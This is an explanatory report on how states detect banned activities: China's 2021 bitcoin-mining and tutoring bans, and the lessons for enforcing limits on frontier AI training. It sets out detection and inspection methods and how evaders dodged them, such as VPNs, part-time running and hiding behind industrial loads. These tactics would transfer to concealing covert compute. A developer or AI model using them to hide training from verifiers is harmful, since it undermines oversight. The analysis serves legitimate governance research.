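# How visible are bitcoin mining, private tutoring and AI training to a state that wants to stop them?

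## What must a state see before it can stop an activity?

In 2021 the Chinese government banned bitcoin mining and for-profit tutoring in school subjects, both of which had operated openly for years. A bitcoin mine is much easier for an inspector to spot, because it is a building full of machines that draw power day and night, while a tutor needs little more than a table and a pupil. Several research groups have since drafted international agreements that would limit or forbid frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable AI models at a given time. Whether such a ban could work depends partly on whether frontier training leaves traces more like those of a mine or those of a tutoring lesson. A trace is anything an enforcer can observe about an activity, such as electricity use, heat, network traffic, payments or equipment purchases.

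### The two bans

China's campaign against bitcoin mining began on 21 May 2021, when a committee of the State Council, the country's cabinet, vowed to crack down on mining and trading to prevent financial risks, as Guo reported in *Chinese Regulators Reaffirm Stance to Maintain Financial Policy Continuity* (2021). The committee announced no measures and stopped short of an outright ban. In September, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency), the central bank and nine other authorities issued a notice banning mining. They forbade new projects, ordered existing ones to wind down, barred power companies from supplying them and prohibited mining under the name of a data centre, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). A notice of 6 February 2026 replaced the 2021 rules on cryptocurrency trading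 but kept the ban on mining, according to 廖 and 夏's law firm commentary, *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (2026).

The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the tutoring rules, *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training*, on 24 July 2021. The rules apply to the nine years of compulsory schooling. Local authorities had to stop approving new companies that taught curriculum subjects to these pupils, and existing companies had to re-register as non-profit institutions. The companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, advertise, or teach at weekends, on public holidays or in school vacations. Schoolteachers who tutored for pay risked losing their qualifications. The ban was narrower than many people think, since a registered non-profit could still teach mathematics on weekday afternoons during term and an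 approved music school could still sell piano lessons.

### What the three activities consist of

The machines in a bitcoin mine contain ASICs, chips built for a single task, in this case guessing numbers. A machine adds a number to a batch of pending bitcoin transactions, runs the result through a fixed mathematical function and checks whether the output falls below a target. A modern machine makes many trillions of guesses a second, and nearly all of them fail. The first miner in the world to hit the target earns newly issued coins. A small miner might wait years for a win, so most join a mining pool, a service that combines miners' computing power and splits the rewards. The machines need electricity, cooling and a modest internet connection, but they work independently, so an owner can split a thousand of them among a hundred basements without slowing any of them down.

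Tutoring requires no equipment. A forbidden lesson differs from a permitted one in the subject, the pupil's age, the hour and what happens to the fee, none of which is visible from the street.

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Specialised chips process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, apply the changes and move on to the next batch. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that developers prefer to keep the chips in one building because they must exchange results after every batch. In distributed training, developers instead place groups of chips at several sites, and the groups exchange updates less often over a network. The same chips can also run a finished model to answer requests, which is called inference.

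The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Four of the draft agreements would forbid runs above a fixed limit, which differs between agreements and ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (a one followed by 24 or 27 zeros), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs up to about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. An H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chips supply it. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 18 H100-equivalents. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy roughly 20,000 H100s for two years. With their cooling, they would draw about 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes use.

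### Noticing, locating, identifying, halting

To stop a hidden activity, a state has to notice a trace, locate its source, show that the source is the forbidden activity, and halt that activity for good. It can succeed at any of the first three steps and still fail at the next.

A state can detect an activity without being able to locate it. BC Hydro, the electricity utility of British Columbia, knew roughly how much power indoor cannabis growers were stealing but did not know where most of it went. A 2006 analysis for the utility put the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year, and a later one raised the figure to 850. Parshall calculates from police records of typical growing rooms that the higher figure implies some 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Yet between 2006 and 2010 the utility recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year.

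A state that knows a site's address may still not know what happens there. In June 2021, officials in Sichuan province announced that they had spotted 26 suspected mining projects and would close those they could confirm were involved, China Daily reported in *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). The same difficulty would arise with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records but could belong to a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine.

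A state that can prove an activity is happening may still fail to stop it. In Iran, the head of the state grid company said that the authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, while a deputy put the number still running at about 700,000. A tutor who loses a classroom can teach the next lesson somewhere else. Research on AI detection offers little guidance on what a state should do after it detects training. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open.

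A declared site is one whose existence and owner the enforcer already knows, so most of this work is done in advance. New Oriental, China's largest education company by market value, had a stock exchange listing and a public brand, so nobody had to search for it. Investors erased 70% of the company's value within days of the first reports of the new rules (Chandler, *China's new edtech restrictions prove its regulatory crackdown has few limits*). The hard cases are undeclared sites, including those that declared businesses set up after a ban.

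### What makes an activity visible

Early arguments for controlling AI through its hardware relied on the size of the trace it leaves. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that nobody could inconspicuously acquire or use the tens of thousands of advanced chips that leading models required. But a trace is visible only if it is large relative to its background. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, some twenty times as much as the average American household. By Parshall's figures, that is at least half the capacity of the small transformer that serves a few homes, where it would be obvious, but only about a thousandth of the load on a 115-kilovolt transmission line, where it would be invisible.

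The background also includes lawful buildings that look like forbidden sites. A building is a candidate site if, from what the enforcer can observe, it could hold the forbidden activity. The number of candidates grows quickly as the activity shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has cooling units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Dividing an activity among many small sites therefore makes each one harder to pick out, but it also gives the enforcer more opportunities to find one by chance.

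Other people also know about each activity. A mine or a computing cluster needs electricians, an internet provider and somebody to replace broken parts; Parshall estimates about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips. A tutor has pupils, their parents and neighbours. Any of these people can let the state notice, locate and identify the activity with a single phone call. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* reports that one Chinese region had opened a platform for the public to report mining. Whether people report an activity depends on their interests, and parents who are paying for a lesson have little reason to do so.

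Finally, some activities cost more to hide than others. A cluster that runs only in office hours looks more like an office, but it does half the work or less, so the owner must buy more chips or wait longer. Hiding behind a larger electricity user is cheaper if the owner can find a willing or inattentive host. Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) reports that investigators found hundreds of miners on the power supply of public institutions in the autumn of that year. Moving from a rented classroom to a pupil's home costs a tutor almost nothing.

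### The arithmetic of inspection and deterrence

Two short formulas show how these quantities interact. Suppose that K hidden sites lie among N candidate sites, and that inspectors visit n of the candidates, chosen at random, once each. Any one hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All K escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself K times, so the chance P of finding at least one is about

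P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 warehouses, ten of which hold illegal mines, inspectors who visit 200 warehouses at random have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one mine. If there were only one mine, the chance would be 20%. Better information has the same effect as more inspectors. If electricity records correctly rule out 750 warehouses without mines, inspectors need to visit only 50 of the remaining 250 for the same 89% chance of finding one of the ten mines.

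The formula assumes that an inspector who enters the right building recognises what is there. Parshall uses it to estimate how many inspections a ban on covert AI training would need, and also gives a version that multiplies n/N by d, the chance that a visit to the right building succeeds. If half the visits to a mine fail, the 89% falls to 65%.

A high chance of finding at least one site can also make enforcement look more effective than it is. In the example, the inspectors should expect to find two mines and miss eight. If the ten mines have separate owners, each owner faces only a 20% risk of being found, and the eight who are missed carry on. This is the usual situation with tutors and small miners. A distributed training run is different because all its sites serve one project, and finding one may lead investigators to the others through network links, payments or staff.

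The second formula concerns the decision to break the rules at all. Parshall takes it from *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 textbook on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. Let p be the chance of being caught, as the evader sees it, G the gain from getting away with it and L the penalty for being caught. Evasion pays on average while p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × G. A rational evader is therefore deterred once

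p > G / (G + L)

If a miner expects to gain 300,000 yuan and risks losing 100,000, the threshold is a 75% risk of detection (300,000 / 400,000). Each of the ten separate owners faces a 20% risk and would go ahead unless the state raised the penalty above 1.2 million yuan. A single owner of all ten mines, who would lose everything if inspectors found any of them, faces an 89% risk and should stop.

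People misjudge their chances, and not every gain comes in money, so the formula is better at showing which way the threshold moves than at predicting its exact level. A developer or government that expects enormous benefits from a forbidden frontier AI model has a very large G, which pushes the threshold towards 100% unless the penalty grows with it. Parshall therefore advises inspectors to aim for a higher chance of detection when the prize is greater, and finds that going from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections.

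### At home and abroad

What a state can observe depends above all on whose territory the activity is in. At home, it can read electricity meters, check building permits and tax records, question employees and send police into buildings. China enforced both of its bans on its own territory, but the central government still had to rely on local officials, who do not always share its priorities. This may be why it made preventing new mines a criterion in judging governments' performance on energy saving (Xinhua, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021).

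A state can monitor a rival with satellites, spies and any inspections the rival has agreed to. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by what they require from the observed country. Satellite surveillance needs no permission, aircraft need access to airspace, and power monitoring needs cooperation from the utilities. A hostile government can refuse that cooperation or falsify the data.

Most research on detecting AI training is about how one state could detect it in a rival state. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare all concern international agreements. Pessimistic findings in this literature often reflect an outsider's limited access, so they apply less to a government policing its own companies. Parshall studies the domestic case, in which the enforcer can trust readings from the grid and from customers' meters. Even there, the law may restrict who can look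 at the data. Parshall notes that businesses in the United States have weaker protection against searches than households do, so a warehouse is legally easier to inspect than a living room.

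## How were bitcoin mines found?

Chinese officials found most of the large mines through the power companies that supplied them. These companies already knew where the mines were, and in May and June 2021 provincial governments told them to name the mines and switch them off. The small mines that remained, often a few machines in an office or a flat, used too little electricity to stand out, so officials found many of them through the mines' internet connections.

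### Lists from the power companies

On 25 May, four days after the State Council committee's announcement, Inner Mongolia's planning commission listed the kinds of premises it would watch. These included industrial parks, data centres, companies' own power plants and internet cafes, according to China Daily. Xinjiang's government told power plants in the Zhundong industrial zone to close the mines there by 9 June. Mines with a combined load of 1.9 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), about as much as 1.5 million American homes use, reportedly shut down, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). Large numbers of customers of Chinese mining pools went offline from 9 June, which supports the report.

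Sichuan's order of 18 June gave local governments two days to close the 26 suspected mining projects. According to the text of the order in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*, the Sichuan branch of State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's electricity network, had inspected and reported all 26. Planning officials were to track and report the projects' electricity use daily, so the meters that had helped to identify the mines would also show whether they had closed.

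The speed of the operation is weak evidence that officials were good at detecting mines. The 26 projects belonged to miners who had tried to work with the government, registered with it and set up in designated industrial zones, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. Most had opened between 2018 and 2021 in Aba, Ganzi, Ya'an, Panzhihua and Liangshan, as listed in Caixin Global's *Sichuan to shutter crypto mining in sweeping crackdown* (2021). Earlier in June, the province's energy bureau had called in the state-owned power companies and asked how many mines they were supplying.

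The order was also meant to find mines that nobody had listed. Every electricity supplier had to investigate its customers, cut off any that were mining and report the results by 25 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies*. A former miner told the news agency AFP that working groups of officials had come to check that operations had stopped and the machines were gone, as reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

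This approach works only if the supplier has a meter and is willing to report the readings. Sichuan and neighbouring Yunnan have many small hydropower stations, and some sold electricity to nearby mines over private lines that State Grid did not meter. At most, State Grid might notice that a station was delivering less power to the network than its river should allow. Fortune (2021) reported that Yunnan's energy bureau aimed its June campaign at these private deals. The Block expected Sichuan's order to work less well against these small mines than against the 26 registered ones.

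### What the September notice added

In September, the planning commission and ten other authorities issued a notice that turned these provincial campaigns into a national routine. It told local governments to list every working mine, with the company behind it, its size, its electricity use and its hashrate (the computing power it uses for mining). According to Huang's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'*, they also had to analyse data on abnormal electricity use and on the power that generators feed into the grid, and inspect large users on site. The generation data could help find mines supplied by the private lines described above, because a power station that diverts its output to a mine sends less to the grid. The notice's ban on supplying mines also covered these lines, and applied to small hydropower firms in particular, according to China Justice Observer.

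Large electricity users are few enough for officials to visit. An official who finds a warehouse drawing several megawatts day and night can ask to see inside. Data centres are harder to check, since lawful ones also run day and night, and miners had often called their premises data centres. As part of its response, Shanghai told data centre operators in 2022 to check their own facilities and their customers' equipment, then sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on the city's public credit register, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

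Officials were to find smaller mines through their internet connections. Every connection has an IP address, a number that tells other computers where to send data. Parshall reports from the Chinese text that the notice instructed officials to take the addresses a monitoring system had linked to mining and trace them to a specific company and physical location. A companion document, the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, committed the central bank and the internet regulator to improving the technology for tracking mining and to saving the records in real time.

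### Tracing miners through their pools

A miner's machines must stay in contact with the mining pool's servers, which have known internet addresses. An investigator with a list of these addresses can ask internet providers which customers are connecting to them. The provider's records give the customer's name and street address, and the electricity account at that address shows how much power the customer is using.

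The state owns China's three large internet providers, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, so the second step was easy. In The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021), one miner described the process, and others said that their provider had telephoned to ask about suspected mining and then sent staff to look. The article also describes a photographed page, apparently from an investigation in Shanghai, that listed miners' addresses, the addresses of their pools and the currency each miner was mining. Most were mining ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, which people could then mine with ordinary graphics cards.

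Jiangsu, a rich industrial province on the east coast, published the most detailed results. In October 2021 its communications regulator announced that it had found 4,502 addresses involved in mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. That is an average load of about 10.8 megawatts for the whole province, or about 2.4 kilowatts per address, roughly what an electric kettle draws while it boils or two American homes use on average.

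Bloomberg calculated that the Jiangsu miners accounted for 0.01% of the province's electricity demand. That is too little to notice in the provincial total, which changes by far more from one hour to the next. Together, the miners used less than a hundredth of the load that Xinjiang reportedly shut off in a single industrial zone. But each of the 4,502 miners had to keep contacting a pool, and this shows up in an internet provider's connection records as clearly for a 2 kW rig as for a 200 MW mine.

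The average of 2.4 kW per address is a poor guide to the size of a typical rig, because several machines can share one address and some addresses probably belonged to single computers that drew far less. Together the addresses made a little over 10,000 trillion guesses a second. Roughly a hundred of the best bitcoin machines of 2021 could have done that with a few hundred kilowatts, so most of the 10.8 MW probably powered graphics cards and older equipment.

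Network traffic is also poor evidence of who is responsible. About a fifth of Jiangsu's addresses belonged to public institutions. In neighbouring Zhejiang, investigators targeting public bodies identified 184 suspect addresses at 77 of them. Visits confirmed mining at 119 addresses (65%), according to Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations*. Another Forkast report, based on an article from the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission, gives slightly different totals and lists 34 state-owned entities that had chosen to mine and 32 that had been "forced" to.

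The word probably refers to malware. Criminals break into badly protected computers and use them to mine for themselves, while the owner pays for the electricity. Peking University (2021) told its departments in November that it had checked the machines that higher authorities had reported, and that most had caught a mining virus, often because of weak passwords. An investigator who traces such a connection to its source finds a machine that is mining without its owner's knowledge.

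Universities then set up their own monitoring. Harbin Engineering University's *虚拟货币“挖矿”行为日常监测与处置规范* (2022) assigns two named staff members to each task. They search traffic logs for signs of mining and block it through the firewall and the domain name system, which computers use to turn a name into an IP address. Looking up a mining pool's name exposes a machine even if the firewall then blocks the connection.

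Some miners soon learned to hide this trace with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a customer's traffic and routes it through a server elsewhere. The internet provider then sees a connection to the VPN but cannot easily tell that the traffic is going to a mining pool. The pools gave miners another reason to use VPNs. In October 2021 AntPool, then the second-largest bitcoin pool, announced that it would refuse connections from mainland China, and BTC.com said it would leave the Chinese market. Miners in China who wanted to stay with these pools then had to appear to be abroad, which also hid them from the police.

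A VPN can hide a miner's internet traffic but not the electricity the machines use. To hide their power use, miners told The Block, they ran their machines for only part of the week or paid factories to let them plug in behind a large industrial load. One said the factory arrangement depended on trust, because anyone there could report the mine. An investigator with both internet and electricity records can catch some miners who have hidden only one trace, but a small rig behind a VPN in a busy factory leaves little evidence in either.

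### What the provincial totals reveal

The ban's effect was also large enough for economists to measure in China's electricity statistics. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) compares four provinces that had held about 90% of Chinese bitcoin mining (Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan) with the rest of the country. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in places affected by a policy and subtracts the change over the same period in places that were not. For example, if electricity use had grown by 3% in the mining provinces and by 8% elsewhere, the method would attribute a fall of five percentage points to the ban.

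George and colleagues used data from January 2018 to July 2023 and took May 2021 as the start of the ban. They adjusted for weather, each province's seasonal pattern and long-term trend, and anything that affected all provinces in the same month. They estimate that monthly electricity consumption fell by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) per mining province, or about 5%. The total fall for the four provinces is 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of national electricity use. A month has about 730 hours, so this equals a constant load of 6.4 GW.

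The comparison is valid only if the two groups of provinces would have kept moving together without the ban. They did so in the year before it, and the estimate barely changed when George and colleagues allowed for Covid restrictions, local economic activity measured by lights at night, and official warnings to provinces that were missing their energy targets. But four provinces are a small group. Coal shortages also led to power cuts in much of China in the autumn of 2021, and if these cuts hit factories in the mining provinces harder than factories elsewhere, some of the fall would be unrelated to mining.

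Consumption fell clearly in three of the provinces but, surprisingly, not in Sichuan, where officials had quickly closed the 26 listed projects. The state-run Global Times had reported that, with the Sichuan closures, over 90% of China's mining capacity had been shut down. George and colleagues suggest that miners there may have continued in secret with electricity from small dams, and note that the province was at first more lenient. The official statistics may also have always omitted some of the power that mines bought over private lines, in which case closing those mines would not have lowered the recorded total.

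If Sichuan's change was zero, the change in the other three provinces must have averaged about 2.1 GW. That is close to the 1.9 GW that reportedly went offline in Xinjiang, so the statistical estimate roughly agrees with the news reports.

A government can use a figure like this to estimate how much mining has stopped, but not to locate any particular building. The figure takes months of data to produce, and the method works only for an industry large enough to change a province's total by several per cent. It would detect nothing at Jiangsu's 4,502 addresses, even if all of them had gone offline on the same day.

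### Why the count of Chinese miners fell to zero

The best-known figures on where bitcoin mining happens come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre. Several large mining pools see the IP addresses of the miners who connect to them and give the centre totals by country and region. George and colleagues explain that these figures assume that the participating pools, which have 32–38% of the world's hashrate, are typical of the rest, and that a miner's IP address shows where the machines are.

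According to these data, China's share of world hashrate fell from about half to zero in July 2021 and was still zero in August. In September it was 22.3%, a Cambridge figure that Parshall quotes. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that the share then stayed at about a fifth until January 2022, when the series ends. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) gives 21% for December 2021, second only to the United States.

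The jump is suspiciously large. If nobody in China had been mining in August, miners there would have had to start up machines equal to about 29% of all those running in the rest of the world (22.3 divided by 77.7) within about a month, just as eleven national authorities were banning the business. A simpler explanation, reported by the South China Morning Post, is that many had been working through the summer behind foreign proxies, servers that pass on traffic under their own address, and stopped using them once they felt safe.

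Zhejiang's investigation supports the same conclusion. Officials there identified 4,699 addresses involved in mining in July, the first month for which Cambridge recorded no mining anywhere in China. The machines at those addresses may have contributed too little to register in a world total, but China's true figure was evidently above zero.

Most of the summer's fall was real, however. The hashrate of the whole bitcoin network can be estimated without knowing where miners are, so proxies don't affect the estimate. George and colleagues found that it dropped after the ban by about as much as China had been contributing. The evidence suggests that most machines stopped in June and July, and that some had secretly restarted by August and became visible in September. Miners moved many of the others abroad.

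George and colleagues also argue that miners have good reason not to use proxies, which delay their messages and make them slightly more likely to lose the race for a reward. This is persuasive where mining is legal, but a miner who risks losing all their equipment will accept a small delay. Even in the United States, George and colleagues suspect that proxies explain part of California's surprisingly high share.

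### Reading the customer's meter

Utilities in other countries had been looking for hidden loads for years, mostly to catch thieves and cannabis growers. Parshall has collected many of these cases in an appendix. Parshall says an AI wrote it, so its figures deserve some caution. Its figures for China match the press reports, except that it treats all the public institutions on Jiangsu's list as victims of hijacking, whereas Bloomberg and The Block report only that the addresses belonged to such institutions.

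A utility can look for hidden loads by screening its customers' meter readings. It calculates each customer's average load by dividing the month's kilowatt-hours by 730, the approximate number of hours in a month. It then looks for customers who exceed a fixed limit, whose use has changed sharply since the previous year, or who use far more than their neighbours. If meters record use every hour or quarter of an hour, the utility can also calculate the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. An ordinary business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while machines that run constantly have one close to 1. Someone still has to visit the customers identified this way, because a large electric heater or a heated swimming pool can also produce a high bill.

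Sacramento's municipal utility used a fixed threshold. According to court filings in a lawsuit against it, the utility sent the police lists of homes that used more than 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014, and had lowered the threshold to 2,800 by 2023. A home using 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month draws an average of 3.8 kW, about three times as much as a typical American home. Although this is one of the lowest published thresholds, a rig drawing 2.4 kW, the Jiangsu average, could run in an otherwise empty flat without reaching it.

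Russian utilities have looked for mines by comparing neighbours' electricity use. A deputy energy minister said in 2022 that a flat using more than 30–40% of its whole building's electricity would look suspicious and be inspected. In Irkutsk, a Siberian region with very cheap household power, the local supplier estimated in 2025 that there were more than 8,000 illegal mining points and that the true number was significantly higher. An electricity cooperative in Kentucky examines any account that uses less than half or more than one and a half times what it did a year earlier. An unusually low reading can mean that someone has tampered with the meter.

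### Comparing what goes in with what is billed

When thieves connect their machines ahead of the meter, it does not record the electricity they use. To look for this theft, a utility can calculate an energy balance. It measures the electricity entering part of the network, then subtracts what customers' meters recorded there and what wires and transformers should lose as heat. Whatever is left has gone to someone who is not paying.

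Suppose a transformer delivers 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a month to a group of streets. The customers' meter readings add up to 90,000, and engineers expect losses of 3,000. The missing 7,000 kilowatt-hours amount to a constant load of 9.6 kW, enough for three or four bitcoin machines. The utility now knows which streets to search. It can check the meters there for signs of tampering and send a crew to measure the current in each cable.

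The method becomes less sensitive higher up the network. If the utility had measured only at the start of the main line, where 2 million kilowatt-hours might pass in a month, an error of one percentage point in its estimate of losses would be 20,000 kilowatt-hours, almost three times the theft. Parshall reports that in one test close to the customers, researchers could detect a theft of about 400 watts and locate it well if it was about 1,000 watts or more. Parshall found no measurement of the smallest theft detectable on a utility's main distribution lines.

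In 2019, two years before the ban, this kind of comparison helped police in Jiangsu catch a mining syndicate. A power company had noticed that several buildings were using vast amounts of electricity although their meters showed little. It could not work out why and went to the police. After two months, the police arrested 22 people and found that the syndicate had been running 4,000 machines on stolen power (Xu, 2019, *Jiangsu Police Bust Crypto Collective That Stole USD2.9 Million in Electricity*).

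The largest effort was BC Hydro's search for cannabis growers who were stealing its power. By December 2015 the utility was comparing the power it supplied with the power it billed at 9,116 points on 1,482 distribution lines, about six per line. Each line served about 1,300 customers on average, so a discrepancy narrowed the search only to a neighbourhood, and field crews then had to find the house. Parshall estimated that the growers' lamps alone drew about 20–32 kW per site, roughly ten times the Jiangsu average per address.

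BC Hydro says that its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%. The comparison across the network probably accounts for only a small part of that reduction. Theft had been falling since 2012, when the utility began to rely on new customer meters, and the utility only started adding measurements from the wider grid in October 2014.

Engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, measured hidden mining more directly. They cut off the internet in two villages without warning and watched the electricity load fall by 3.2 MW, the equivalent of about 900 machines. The method works because a bitcoin machine stops mining when it loses its connection to its pool. It shows how much mining is going on, but not in which houses.

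Parshall's appendix also has figures from several large national campaigns. They are hard to compare, because some count machines and others count sites.

| Place | What the authorities found | Average load | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu, China | 4,502 addresses | 2.4 kW per address | Connections to mining pools |
| Iran | 240,000 machines in three years | 3.3 kW per machine | Not stated |
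| Dagestan, Russia | About 900 machines | 3.6 kW per machine | Fall in load after an internet cut |
| British Columbia, Canada | Cannabis growers stealing power | 20–32 kW per site, lighting only | Customer meters, later energy balance |
| Kazakhstan | 106 mining farms | About 240 kW per farm | Not stated |
| Malaysia | 14,489 premises from 2020 to 2025 | Not stated | Demand spikes, meter checks, transformer meters |

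Iran's 3.3 kW is the power one machine draws, and the authorities may have found most of the machines in large groups. Kazakhstan's financial monitoring agency reported seizing more than 67,000 devices and cutting daily consumption by 600 megawatt-hours, which is less than 0.4 kW per device. Either many of the devices were graphics cards, which draw less power than bitcoin machines, or one of the totals is wrong.

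### Loads that pay their bills

In almost all these cases the utility was losing money because the miner or grower was stealing electricity or running a business on a cheap household tariff. By early 2018 Chelan County in Washington State had listed 28 unauthorised mining operations and shut down 19. Most of the miners it pursued were paying customers, but they had not asked permission for such heavy use and should have been paying a higher rate. In November 2021 China's planning commission also announced punitive prices for any institution on the residential tariff that inspectors caught mining, according to CGTN (2021).

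A miner who rents a commercial building, asks for a large enough connection and pays the commercial rate gives the utility no such reason to investigate. An energy balance will not find the mine, because the utility bills for all the electricity it supplies there. Screening the meters for high load factors might find it, but only if somebody runs the search and is willing to question a good customer. Parshall concludes that such a load would be found only if a regulator demanded the search. The same applies to AI chips on a commercial meter.

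Even when utilities want to find a hidden load, data analysis may supply few of the leads. In 2013, five suppliers told the British energy regulator that 8% of their leads on electricity theft came from data analysis, 47% from people who read or maintained meters, and 24% from tip-offs, the police and other sources. Analysis has improved since then, but following it up still takes many visits. The Spanish utility Endesa carried out about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found fraud in about 17% of them.

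China's government ordered power companies to look for miners, whether or not they were paying for their electricity, and Sichuan's suppliers had only a week to check all their customers. The companies still needed prompting. State Grid later sent its provincial branches new notices reminding them to remove miners from the network, according to Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners*, and several provinces scheduled another round of inspections.

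## Why was tutoring hard to find once it left the classroom?

The visible part of Chinese tutoring consisted of listed companies, licensed centres, apps, advertisements and bank accounts holding fees that parents had paid in advance. It shrank by more than nine-tenths within about a year of the 2021 ban. The hidden part consisted of tutors teaching one child or a few in private homes. Nobody has a reliable figure for its size, because officials usually learn of a private lesson only when somebody tells them.

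### How fast the visible layer shrank

The Ministry of Education counted 124,000 academic tutoring centres before the ban and about 5,000 in 2022, a fall of 96%, according to China Services Info's *Guideline targets non-academic tutoring centers*. The number of online providers fell from 263 to 34. Officials already held each licensed company's details, and a company that failed to re-register lost its right to teach.

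The largest companies gave up quickly. TAL Education, listed on the New York Stock Exchange, stopped teaching school subjects to pupils in grades one to nine at the end of 2021. Its net revenue fell by 76.8% in the following financial year, according to *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). "Double reduction" is the common name for the policy, which also cut homework.

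Job advertisements and company registrations show the same collapse. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares cities with many school-age children, where the industry had been larger, with cities that had fewer. It estimates that the ban removed more than three million job openings in four months and cost the government at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. These totals are rough extrapolations, but national data on tutoring jobs also show a sharp drop after July 2021.

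Advertising exposed tutoring companies because a business with hundreds of places to fill has to reach parents it does not know, and officials can find it through the same advertisements. Feng's *China reiterates ban on online and offline advertising for off-campus tutoring* reports that the market regulator had uncovered 1,570 cases of illegal advertising and imposed 30.6 million yuan in fines, or about 19,500 yuan per case.

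Prepaid fees could turn parents into witnesses, because a company that took the money and disappeared left many of them with receipts and a reason to complain. Officials limited prepayment to three months or 60 lessons, partly to protect parents from such companies (Xinmin Evening News, 2023).

The official counts probably overstate how many classrooms closed. Liu and colleagues counted the tutoring businesses listed on Gaode, a Chinese map app, and saw little decline after the ban. Some listings may have been out of date, and some centres had switched to art or sport, but others carried on illegally. Sixth Tone's *China Is Cracking Down on ‘Hidden’ Tutoring Schools* reports that the ministry found as many as 3,000 firms teaching school subjects without permission in the second quarter of 2022. That is more than half the number of centres that still had a licence.

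### What a private lesson leaves behind

Tutors who left the classroom often changed their job titles too. According to The Standard's *Education rules just got stricter*, the ministry complained that some tutoring had "put on a different vest". It listed tutors posing as housekeepers, live-in helpers or providers of "cultural communication", and classes posing as summer camps. These disguises matter mainly to tutors who still need to advertise, since someone who teaches a dozen children can fill every hour through recommendations. Xinmin Evening News reported that parents in some school classes had set up chat groups that excluded the teacher and hired a tutor together, an arrangement known as "crowdfunded private tutoring".

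Paybments are weak evidence of tutoring. A parent who sends 200 yuan to the same person every Saturday might be paying for algebra, piano or cleaning. A payment company could list everyone who receives many such transfers, but the list would include many lawful music teachers and cleaners, and somebody would still have to tell an official what each person was selling.

Neighbours may notice children arriving at the same hour each week. School staff may hear pupils talk about a tutoring lesson, or see that a child already knows next month's material. Licensed centres notice when their pupils leave for a cheaper or more flexible competitor. In The Star's *China crushes rumours of after-school tutoring comeback with huge fine*, a teacher at a licensed centre in Shanghai said that unregistered businesses were winning over her company's students. These observers have only suspicions, which have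 no effect until someone reports them.

Lessons are also brief, so an inspector with the right address still has to arrive at the right time. Suppose that 20 flats on an estate of 1,000 each host one two-hour lesson a week, and inspectors visit 100 flats at random, once each, during the 40 hours a week when lessons are likely. Each flat has a 10% chance of being visited, and a visit to the right flat has a 5% chance of falling during the lesson. Each lesson therefore has a 0.5% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 10%. If the same 20 flats held mining machines that ran day and night, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%.

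An inspector who walks in on a lesson still has to prove that it is paid. Helping a neighbour's child with homework is illegal only if it is done for money. If the tutor and the parent both say that nobody paid, a textbook on the table is little evidence that anyone did.

### Why families keep quiet

The parents who buy an illegal lesson know the most about it but have little reason to report it. A parent who reports the tutor loses the lessons, may lose the trust of the other families in the group and gains nothing, since officials punish tutors and only urge parents not to take part. By contrast, many of the witnesses at a bitcoin mine or an AI company are employees or contractors, who may have less to lose if the work stops.

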